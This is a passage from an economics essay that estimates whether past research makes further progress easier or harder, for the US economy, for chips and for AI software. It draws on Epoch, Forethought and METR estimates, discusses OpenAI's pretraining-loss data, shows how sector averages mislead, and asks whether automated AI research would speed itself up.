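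The other possibility is that research would have raised productivity much faster if other factors had not held productivity back. Research inputs tripled over about 40 years, which is 2.7% a year. Researchers' pay rose by about 0.8% a year after inflation, so the number of effective researchers grew by about 1.9% a year. With λ = 1 and steady growth, φ would be positive if ideas alone would have raised productivity by more than 1.9% a year, far less than the 4.3% needed in the series that starts in the 1930s. If TFP grew by 1% a year, other factors would need to have reduced growth by just under one percentage point for four decades, which is large but conceivable.

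### Can research pay better while productivity stagnates?

Using Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the financial return on an extra dollar of research capital has doubled. They ask why companies keep expanding research if its productivity is falling by 8% to 10% a year. Managers should have noticed such a decline, but business publications hardly discuss it.

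They explain this with a standard condition for investment. A firm keeps investing in research until the return only just covers the cost of financing plus the value the research loses each year as it becomes obsolete. Financing and after-tax costs fell over the period, so a higher return must mean research becomes obsolete faster. For example, if interest is 5% and research loses 15% of its value a year, the return has to be 20%. If the return doubles to 40% and interest doesn't rise, research must be losing at least 35% a year.

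The likely reason is competition. When one company introduces a better product, its rivals' research loses commercial value, as Nokia's did when Apple and Google improved the smartphone. The company's revenue can grow by much more than the economy's productivity, because some of the new revenue is taken from rivals. Firms can therefore earn high returns on research while the economy as a whole grows slowly.

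The doubling of returns is good evidence that companies aren't wasting their money, but it is compatible with a negative φ for the economy, for the same reason that the high returns on farm research are.

### Which explanations could change the sign?

Measuring knowledge by patents makes φ positive without any other adjustment. When knowledge is measured by TFP, falling researcher ability comes closest to making φ positive. Adjusting for it raises φ to about zero with Ekerdt and Wu's own figures, and to −0.3 with the faster growth in researcher numbers. Setting λ to 0.75 as well would raise the −0.3 to about zero. Missing innovation or a drag from other factors could also make φ positive, but only if it were large and lasted for decades. Adjusting for research equipment or firms' higher financial returns could not make φ positive.

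American TFP therefore probably still has a negative φ, but −2.1 looks too low. A value between −1 and 0 seems more plausible for the period since 1960, and a slightly positive one is possible. Such values would put the economy's φ much closer to that of chips than the usual comparison does, though still below it.

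## Are returns positive for AI software?

The φ for AI software seems to lie between those for chips and the economy as a whole. Most estimates are slightly above zero, but the best-measured case is slightly below. Nearly all of them are uncertain enough that φ could have either sign, which fits Trammell's caution.

People who study AI progress usually report r, the returns to research, instead of φ. With λ = 1, the conversion is

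φ = 1 − 1/r

φ is therefore zero when r is exactly 1, positive when r is higher and negative when r is lower. For example, an r of 2 means a φ of 0.5, and an r of 0.5 means a φ of −1. With any other λ, φ is 1 − λ/r and changes sign at r = λ.

### Measuring better software

Software has no natural unit like the transistor, so researchers measure it by the computing power it saves. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* calls this a compute-equivalent gain of 2. It compares a small language model trained with and without some well-known improvements. Three of these improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5: two changes to the model's design and a faster way of running one of its main steps.

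Experiments like this cover only a few changes at a time. To estimate the overall pace, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares 231 models of different ages and sizes and tries to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. Epoch found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023 (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI.

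That interval matters a great deal because r is proportional to the growth rate of software efficiency. Doubling every 14 months is continuously compounded growth of 59% a year, while doubling every 5 months is 166%. For the same research effort, the faster rate gives an r nearly three times as high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for gains of tenfold or more a year, which would be at least 230%.

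"Software" also includes the data that a model learns from, and better data may explain most of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every combination of year-by-year public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 63% a year.

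Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity. They also think the main achievement of model research was to make much larger training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency at a fixed size mostly misses.

### Chess engines, image recognition and logic puzzles

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, which gave them a detailed history of software efficiency from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

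Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of that work, gives an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15. This implies a φ of about −0.2, but an r of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so a small positive φ is quite possible.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate, so they used Bayesian estimation. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The medians in this table come from Forethought's report, and the values of φ follow from them if λ = 1.

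| Software | Median r | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 0.7 |

All four medians are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. For image recognition, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which corresponds to φ between −0.25 and 0.6.

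Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish because its data are better. Another reason to discount the four medians is that using only average growth rates would have made r for Stockfish far too high. Nobody has a full history for the other fields to check whether using one would lower their estimates too.

However, Stockfish may be a poor guide to AI in general. Its efficiency jumped in 2020 when developers introduced neural networks, an idea from outside chess programming, and the count of chess tests leaves out the research behind that idea. Stockfish also only plays chess, whereas a better method for training language models can improve many abilities at once.

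Forethought also estimates returns for algorithms in general, including those unrelated to AI. The typical class of algorithm became about 28% more efficient a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4 and a φ of 0.75. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the number of people who do may have grown much faster or slower than 7% a year.

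### Who did the research?

Language models matter most for the question of AI improving itself. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for them in two ways and got different results.

They first counted papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, and then papers on image recognition and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates of r were roughly 1.2 to 1.8 across the three fields and highest for language models, so φ would be about 0.2 to 0.4. The uncertainty was large enough that r could plausibly be above or below 1.

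A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. Nearly all language models, for instance, use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and were largely inspired by work on image recognition. Adding every paper on image recognition would be no better, because most have no bearing on language. Papers are also a poor measure of research at companies that train large models and publish few of their methods.

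Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. They took software efficiency to be growing at 110% a year, or threefold, and assumed that this growth was steady. r is then the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input:

| Research input | Growth per year | r | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 85% | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Computing power only | 130% | 0.85 | −0.2 |
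| Both, with two thirds of the weight on computing | 115% | 0.96 | −0.05 |

All of these rates compound continuously, and mixing them with ordinary yearly rates would give the wrong r. A staff growing at a continuous rate of 85% increases by 134% over a year. Dividing software's continuous 110% by that 134% would give an r of about 0.8, but the correct figure for staff alone is 1.29.

The weight of two thirds is an estimate of computing's share of OpenAI's research costs. Ho and Whitfill thought the true share was between 59% and 75%, which gives an r between 0.99 and 0.93. If the share were below about 56%, r would be above 1. The figure for computing power comes from spending, so if a dollar bought more computing each year, the real input grew faster than spending and r is lower.

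However, counting only one company probably makes r too low. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have grown more slowly. If the research that drives language models, inside and outside the company, grew by 80% a year, r would be about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill mention the possible reply that outside ideas may contribute little because nobody has tested them on the largest models.

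The growth rate of software is at least as uncertain as the research input. If that input grows at 115% a year, Epoch's interval of 5 to 14 months per doubling implies an r between 0.5 and 1.4 and a φ between −0.9 and 0.3. If software improved tenfold each year, r would be about 2.

### Did faster computers do some of the work?

Between 2012 and 2025, AI researchers had rapidly growing computing power, which let them run more and larger experiments. An estimate that counts only people or papers attributes to them everything the extra computing power contributed. In the OpenAI example, leaving out computing power raises r from 0.96 to 1.29 and changes the sign of φ.

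Bigger computers can also make an algorithm look better without making it easier to discover. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests how much various improvements help at different scales. Two improvements account for 88% of the gains at 2023 levels of computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale. One is replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save a larger fraction of the computing power in a large training run than in a small one.

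Most of the other improvements in the experiments help equally at every scale, but together they raise efficiency less than tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a total gain of 6,930-fold, much of which depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments. Measuring progress on small models would therefore show much slower growth, and a much lower r, from the same research.

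This doesn't necessarily mean that r is low for today's large models. The transformer would keep its advantage if computing power stopped growing. But researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale because nobody had worked at that scale before, and those discoveries would become rarer if computing power stayed fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence against extrapolating from past software progress, and says it could support either side of the debate about self-improving AI.

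Historical data can't easily separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power, because both grew quickly at the same companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can replace computing power, but two reasonable versions of its model gave opposite answers.

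### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to correct for these problems one at a time. It starts from the r of 1.4 for image recognition and arrives at 1.2 for the first AI systems able to do all AI research. The difference is small because some large adjustments mostly cancel out.

| Adjustment | r afterward | φ with λ = 1 |
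|---|---|---|
| None (efficiency of training in image recognition) | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning and other later improvements add to the gains | 4 | 0.75 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | 0.7 |
| Researchers can no longer move to larger hardware | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

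The adjustment for capability has the largest effect. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the saving to train a smarter model instead of a cheaper one. Forethought estimates that the smarter model helps research as much as two doublings of the number of AI researchers would. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the smarter model were worth only one doubling, the same calculation would give an r of 0.6 and a φ of −0.7.

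Forethought's hardware adjustment multiplies r by 9/16 to allow for the difference between two measurements of training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months, but held the level of performance fixed, which leaves out gains that appeared only at larger scales.

For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software can improve about ten-billion-fold before reaching a physical limit, and that r falls steadily to zero on the way there. Very little evidence supports either assumption, although r must fall eventually.

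Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on each side of the median. With λ = 1, φ could be between −1.5 and 0.7. The Forethought report from March gave an earlier range for r of 0.5 to 2, also for fixed hardware, so φ would be between −1 and 0.5.

The August model, however, sets λ at 0.6 rather than 1 and weights research labor and computing power equally, so the exponent on labor is 0.3. An r of 1.2 then means a β of 0.25 and a φ of 0.75. Even the lowest r in the range, 0.4, gives a φ of 0.25. On these assumptions, existing software makes the next absolute gain easier across the whole range, although r may still be too low for growth to accelerate. The sign of φ is therefore as sensitive to λ for AI software as it is for the economy, but for software a low λ would make it fairly safe to conclude that φ is positive.

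### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies have better data than outside researchers, and in November 2026 OpenAI published some of its own. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

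METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each doubling of computing power lowers loss by less than the one before.

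The acceleration doesn't give a value for r, because loss can fall when the software improves or when the company trains a bigger model on more computers. Estimating r would require removing the effect of the computers, converting the rest into software efficiency and comparing that with the growth of research effort. METR (2026) made a similar point in July about capability scores. Before crediting a speed-up in scores to AI's own research, one has to estimate how much came from human researchers and training compute.

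Part of the acceleration may also be the delayed effect of earlier progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of research at once and use computing power it had already built up. gw presents this as the default explanation rather than an established fact.

The record fits this account fairly well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is more than the fitted line falls in the whole period up to February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The slow trend before 2026 is therefore an average of a quick fall and a long plateau. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and the 2026 model with a loss of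 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year, which is about twice the earlier trend rather than seven times.

The plateau may be partly a measurement error. Language models divide text into units called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it does this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a figure not corrected for this would understate progress. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

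Loss also misses everything after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and its successor o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

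In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov finds the same pattern in models anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). An estimate of r based on loss would therefore have been too low for the years when companies concentrated on reinforcement learning, and it could be too high now if they have shifted effort back to pretraining.

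Broader indices don't show a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR note that suggests a possible reason. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which could affect capability scores without affecting loss.

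### Higher returns or more research?

Even if software progress really has sped up, r may not have changed. Whether it has depends on how much research effort grew, as with the slowdown in Moore's law.

Suppose that software efficiency was growing at 110% a year and that this rate doubled smoothly to 220% over the next twelve months. Efficiency would have risen almost fivefold during the year. With λ = 1, the implied returns depend on how much research input rose over the same period:

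| Rise in research input | r | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 15-fold | 0.8 | −0.3 |

Research input was already hard to count because of missing papers and outside ideas. Headcount now also leaves out the research done by AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *Notes* about Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had before AI. Code is only one part of research, but Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, AI had at least doubled what each researcher could do.

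If staff and computing power grew at OpenAI's earlier rates, research input would rise 3.2-fold in a year. Doubling each researcher's output would raise that to about 4-fold if labor has a third of the weight. With the acceleration in the table, r would be about 2.3, well above 1. So a sustained doubling of the pace would be good evidence for a positive φ, provided no other factors were involved.

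But the table assumes that the constant in the equation stayed the same, and it may well have risen, since a single improvement in how a company works can raise it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related model in which higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether progress feeds on itself. Clearing a two-year backlog would also look like a rise in the constant, followed by a return to the old rate.

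In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have sped up because it started training models to reason through reinforcement learning, later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a steady rate.

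A single step like this is weak evidence for a high r, and also weak evidence against one, because the public data are sparse and AI may have begun to provide real help at the same time that reinforcement learning arrived.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used existing estimates to calculate roughly how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without outside help, but that it seemed to be getting stronger. Their result applies to AI that does only part of the research, so it doesn't show that φ is negative. In a later note on the paper, two of them call the calibration very loose and say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress.

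### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think economists have already learned most of what they can from the historical data. Staff, computing power and software all grew together, so the data contain too little independent variation for a more elaborate statistical model to help much. They propose creating that variation deliberately.

A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. If researchers with small budgets did nearly as well, past progress probably came mostly from researchers' work rather than computing power. Other experiments could test whether methods developed on small models still work on large ones, or hold the algorithm fixed while changing the data, as Patel and Han did at small scale.

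Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the results of good experiments could still be used in a wrong model. The equation behind r comes from economies whose research effort grows by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it would still hold if effort grew a thousandfold in a few years. The most useful experiments would also need as much computing power as the largest training runs, so only a few companies could run them.

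## How can an economy-wide average hide differences between sectors?

Chips and software are part of the economy, so economy-wide estimates include them. An economy-wide φ can be negative even if φ is strongly positive in one sector, and it can change even if research hasn't become easier or harder in any sector.

### Two sectors

In a hypothetical economy made up of computing and everything else, research effort grows by 4% a year in both sectors. If λ is 1 and growth is steady, each sector's technology grows at 4% divided by its β. That is 20% a year in computing, where β is 0.2, and 1% in the rest of the economy, where β is 4. Both rates have to be for productivity, because transistor counts cannot be added to the output of farms and hospitals.

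If computing has a weight of 5%, total growth is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

φ is 0.8 in computing and −3 in the rest of the economy. An economist who sees only the totals would divide 4% by 1.95% to get a β of 2.05, and so would estimate φ as −1.05, which is far from its value in either sector.

| Weight of computing | Total growth per year | Apparent β | Apparent φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.19% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
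| 5% | 1.95% | 2.05 | −1.05 |
| 16% | 4.04% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 6.70% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only the weight differs between the rows. With equal growth in research effort, the apparent β is the weighted harmonic mean of the two sectors' values:

1 ÷ apparent β = 0.05 ÷ 0.2 + 0.95 ÷ 4

Small values strongly affect a harmonic mean. With computing weighted at 5%, the ordinary average of 0.2 for computing and 4 for the rest of the economy would be 3.8. The harmonic mean is about half that, because computing supplies slightly more than half of all growth. The formula is easier to remember in terms of the returns to research, r, because the economy's r is the ordinary weighted average of the sectors' r, here 5% of 5 plus 95% of 0.25, or 0.49.

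The harmonic mean no longer applies if research effort grows faster in one sector than in the other. Suppose computing does 20% of the research but still has a weight of 5% in output. Total research effort grows by 4% a year in every row of the next table:

| Growth of effort in computing | Growth of effort in the rest | Total growth | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.19% | 3.4 |
| 4% | 4% | 1.95% | 2.05 |
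| 8% | 3% | 2.71% | 1.5 |

The apparent β can even fall outside the range of the sectors' values. If computing did 60% of the research but had a weight of only 1%, and effort grew by 8% in computing and 1% elsewhere, the apparent β would be 8, twice the β of the sector with the stronger diminishing returns. This happens because most of the extra research goes to a sector with little weight in the total.

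### What sets the weights

An industry's weight in economy-wide TFP growth depends on its share of output. If economists measure the industry's productivity by value added (sales minus purchases from other industries), its weight is its share of total value added. If they measure it by sales, its weight is its sales divided by total value added, known as a Domar weight. Domar weights add up to more than 1 because industries sell to each other. Both methods give the same contribution to TFP growth. For example, in an economy with total value added of $10,000, a chip industry with sales of $100 and value added of $60 has a weight of 1% by sales and 0.6% by value added. A 10% productivity gain measured on sales is a 16.7% gain measured on value added, and either way it adds 0.1% to the total.

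Computing makes up a small share of the American economy. *U.S. Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2015) divides the economy into three groups of industries. Industries that produce information technology (IT), including data processing and computer system design, made up 2.5% of value added between 1947 and 2012. Industries that use IT heavily made up about 47.5%, and the rest made up half. The figures end before the boom in AI hardware, so the share of IT producers may be higher now.

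A sector's share of spending also depends on its prices, which fall quickly when its productivity rises quickly. In the two-sector example, computing gets about 19% a year cheaper relative to everything else. The effect on its share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers switch to computing as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is 1, they buy just enough more to keep computing's share constant. If it is 0.5, the share falls from 5% to 1% in about 17 years. If it is 1.5, the share passes 16% in about 13 years, and the economy's apparent φ becomes positive.

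A sector's shrinking share of the economy can also look like research getting harder. If computing's share fell from 5% to 1% at a steady rate over 40 years, total growth would slow from 1.95% to 1.19%. Bloom and colleagues' method would give a β of about 3.6 for the whole period, higher than the apparent β at either the start or the end, because the method treats the slowdown as a further fall in research productivity.

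IT's share of the value of the American capital stock grew in the late twentieth century even as prices fell, because companies kept finding uses for cheaper computers. Jorgenson and colleagues put that share at 1.4% in 1960, 5.3% in 1995 and 6.4% in 2001, before it fell to 5.1% in the years after the dot-com crash. Farming productivity has also grown quickly for generations, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, and farming's share of American output has fallen to around 1%.

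### How much of productivity growth comes from computing?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), a trade group, cites estimates by Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels that semiconductors made up 0.4% of the American economy from 1960 to 2007 but supplied 2.9% of real growth and 30.3% of "innovation-driven" growth, meaning growth in TFP. For so small an industry to supply that share of TFP growth, its productivity must have grown about 75 times as fast as the economy's.

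The semiconductor industry's 30.3% share of TFP growth is large partly because total TFP growth is so small in these accounts. The industry's productivity gains were presumably no larger than its whole contribution to the economy, which was 2.9% of real growth. If those gains were 30.3% of all TFP growth, TFP supplied at most about a tenth of economic growth. Real growth was about 3.3% a year, so semiconductors contributed roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. That would be only about 6% of the 1.5% annual growth in the TFP series that Bloom and colleagues use, which adds back the contribution of research spending.

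Between 2000 and 2005, IT-producing industries accounted for almost half of US total factor productivity (TFP) growth but slightly more than 3% of value added. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels (2016), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar U.S. Economic Growth*, also find that productivity gains since World War II came disproportionately from these industries. However, an industry's share of TFP growth can look large because productivity fell in other industries, as it did in legal and educational services between 1995 and 2012.

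These figures leave out much of what computing does for other industries. When a bank buys cheaper computers and produces more with them, economists count the gain as growth in the bank's capital, not in its TFP. Computers also contribute more to the bank's output than their purchase price suggests, because they lose value quickly and must earn it back. With interest at 5%, a $1,000 computer that loses 30% of its value a year must earn $350 a year, whereas a building worth the same that loses 3% must earn $80. In Jorgenson and colleagues' data, IT's share of the services that capital provides peaked at 15.8% in 2000, more than twice its share of the capital stock. If capital receives 35% of income, IT capital had a weight of about 5.5% in total output that year, separate from the weight of the industries that make the equipment.

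The right weight for computing is its producers' share of output when measuring TFP, but a measure of living standards should also count the gains to users. If statisticians miss some of the improvement in computers when they measure prices, that gain appears in the TFP of the companies that use computers, so β looks too high for computing and too low for its customers.

### Why do industries grow at different rates?

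In the two-sector example, productivity grows faster in computing only because β is lower there. Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, found much the same for real industries. In their model, all industries have the same λ and the same long-run growth rate of research inputs. Productivity growth multiplied by β is therefore equal across industries, so they can infer each industry's φ from its productivity growth alone. For groups of industries, they use the same weighted harmonic mean of 1 − φ as in the two-sector example.

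Productivity growth for 14 kinds of capital goods was inferred from how fast their quality-adjusted prices fell between 1947 and 2000. λ was set at 0.3. The last column of this table shows what φ would be with λ = 1, which requires dividing every β by 0.3.

| Industry | Productivity growth per year | φ with λ = 0.3 | φ with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and office equipment | 20.5% | 0.96 | 0.9 |
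| Communication equipment | 10.2% | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| All capital goods | 3.4% | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Buildings and other structures | 1.8% | 0.57 | −0.4 |
| Consumer goods other than durables | 0.8% | −0.04 | −2.5 |

With λ = 1, the gap in φ between computers and consumer goods is very close to the usual gap between chips (0.8) and the whole economy (−2.1). This is only weak confirmation, because the calculation doesn't use each industry's own research spending. If the computer industry grew quickly because its research budget did, the calculated φ would be too high.

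Ngai and Samaniego later changed their explanation of why productivity growth differs between industries. *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries* (2009) allowed industries to differ in more ways and compared three possible causes. Differences in how much research relies on capital couldn't account for the differences in productivity growth. Differences in how much new knowledge builds on old knowledge could, but they led to wrong predictions about how much research each industry does. That left diminishing returns to research activity, which is also the dominant factor in the article published under the same title in 2011.

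"Diminishing returns to research activity" sounds like β, but it is listed separately from the effect of existing knowledge, so it seems closer to λ, the gain from doing more research at the same time. The distinction matters for the sign of φ because long-run growth depends only on the ratio of λ to β. In the two-sector example, the rest of the economy would also grow by 1% a year if its β were 0.2, as in computing, and its λ were 0.05. φ would then be 0.8 in both sectors. A λ of 0.05 is hard to believe, since doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by less than 4%. But a more moderate difference in λ could explain part of the gap in growth, in which case the sectors would differ less in φ than their growth rates suggest.

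### More products, the same research on each

In the late 1990s, several economists, including Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, proposed that research productivity might appear to fall across the whole economy even if it stayed constant for every product. This could happen because a growing economy makes more kinds of products, and researchers spread out across them.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2% a year. Later there are 8,000 researchers and 800 products. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2% a year, so average productivity also grows by 2%. Dividing that growth by the total number of researchers makes research productivity appear to fall eightfold, although each team of ten achieves as much as before. β is zero for every product, but the apparent β for the economy is well above zero. Any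 weighted average of the products' values would be zero, so the choice of weights can't explain the difference. The difference arises because total research effort grows while effort per product stays constant.

Bloom and colleagues answer by considering two cases. In the first, all growth comes from new products, as when electricity followed steam power, and existing products never improve. The level of technology is then the number of products, which all researchers are working to increase, so economy-wide totals are the right data. Those totals show research productivity falling steeply. In the second case, growth comes from improving existing products, so products have to be examined individually. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied chips and crops, and most of these studies show the same fall.

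This is a good answer to the claim that research productivity is constant. The sign of φ is a separate matter, because new products could hide a φ that is below 1 but still positive. With λ = 1 and steady growth,

β for each product = (growth of total effort − growth in the number of products) ÷ growth of technology

Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown by 4.3% a year and TFP by 1.5%. At those rates, φ for the average product would be positive if the number of products had grown by more than 2.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues cite work suggesting that the number of products grows about as fast as the population, which is roughly 1.2% a year in the United States. That would raise φ from −1.9 to about −1.1, so the spread of research over more products could explain a good part of why the average is so low, but probably not why it is negative.

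The theory also works only if the number of products happens to grow at exactly the right rate relative to the economy, as Charles Jones pointed out in a comment that Ngai and Samaniego cite. If it grew more slowly than the number of researchers, each product would have more and more researchers, and growth would keep speeding up. If it grew faster, research on each product would dwindle.

### Counting computing twice

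A two-sector model that uses the chip estimate for computing and the economy-wide estimate for everything else counts computing twice, because the economy-wide figure already includes computing's productivity gains and its research. In the two-sector example, using the apparent β of 2.05 for the rest of the economy instead of its true value of 4 would make that sector grow by 1.95% a year. Total growth would then be 2.85% instead of 1.95%.

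If research effort grew equally fast in every sector, removing one with a low β would leave a higher β for the rest, and so a φ more negative than the average. But computing research has grown from almost nothing in the 1930s, so the remaining research effort has grown more slowly than the total, which reduces β for the rest. The next table compares the two effects for the American economy, with a weight of 2.5% for computing and assuming steady growth, for which the economy-wide β is 2.9.

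| Computing's share of research by the 2000s | β for the rest if computing supplied 10% of TFP growth | β for the rest if computing supplied 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Same share throughout | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| From near zero to 20% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| From near zero to 40% | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| From near zero to 60% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

If computing supplied 30% of TFP growth, β for the rest of the economy is above 2.9 unless computing came to do about three fifths of all research. If it supplied 10%, a research share of about a fifth is enough to reverse the direction of the correction. That share is quite plausible, because the official spending series counts software as well as research. So the correction probably makes φ more negative if computing's contribution to growth was large, but could make it less negative if the contribution was small. φ for the rest of the economy stays between −1.2 and −3.0 throughout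 the table.

The correction matters more if the economy-wide φ is close to zero, as it may be for the period since 1960. If φ were exactly zero for the whole economy, computing supplied 30% of growth and research effort grew equally fast everywhere, φ for the rest of the economy would be about −0.4. An economy-wide φ near zero could therefore combine a small sector where φ is well above zero with a large one where it is below.

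If computing also passed knowledge to other industries, some of those industries' growth came from outside their own research, and their true β is higher still. Ngai and Samaniego looked for such transfers in American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. In all 14 industries they compared, patents mostly cited earlier patents from the same industry, so the effect may be small. But citations don't measure the benefits of using better computers, such as the help a chemist gets from a faster one.

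### When the average is the right number

The average predicts growth well if research effort changes by the same proportion in every sector and the sectors' weights stay about the same. In the two-sector example, if research effort grew by 8% a year in both sectors instead of 4%, total growth would eventually double to 3.9%, as the apparent β of 2.05 predicts. An economist could use the average to estimate how a falling population would affect growth, as long as the number of researchers fell by about the same proportion in every field.

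An economy-wide average gives the wrong growth forecast if the change in research effort is concentrated in one sector. Suppose that computing does 20% of the research and that extra researchers raise the growth of total effort from 4% to 4.8% a year. The average predicts total growth of 2.34%, but total growth is 2.95% if all the extra researchers work in computing and 2.19% if they all work elsewhere. AI might automate research in some fields long before others, which is one reason models such as Davidson and colleagues' treat the sectors separately.

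## Would high returns make AI progress speed itself up?

Once AI does all the research on AI software, progress accelerates by itself if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Estimates for AI software are close to 1, but even a reliable r of 1.5 wouldn't show that progress will accelerate. The condition assumes that no step of the research still depends on people, that doubling AI labor helps as much as doubling the number of researchers used to, and that the returns measured in the past persist.

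The last assumption can't hold forever. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) compares AI to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. Growth sped up because more people could grow more food and also think of better ways to farm. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 as any such process nears a physical limit, so acceleration is only one part of an S-shaped curve.

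### When AI does only part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption of full automation. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

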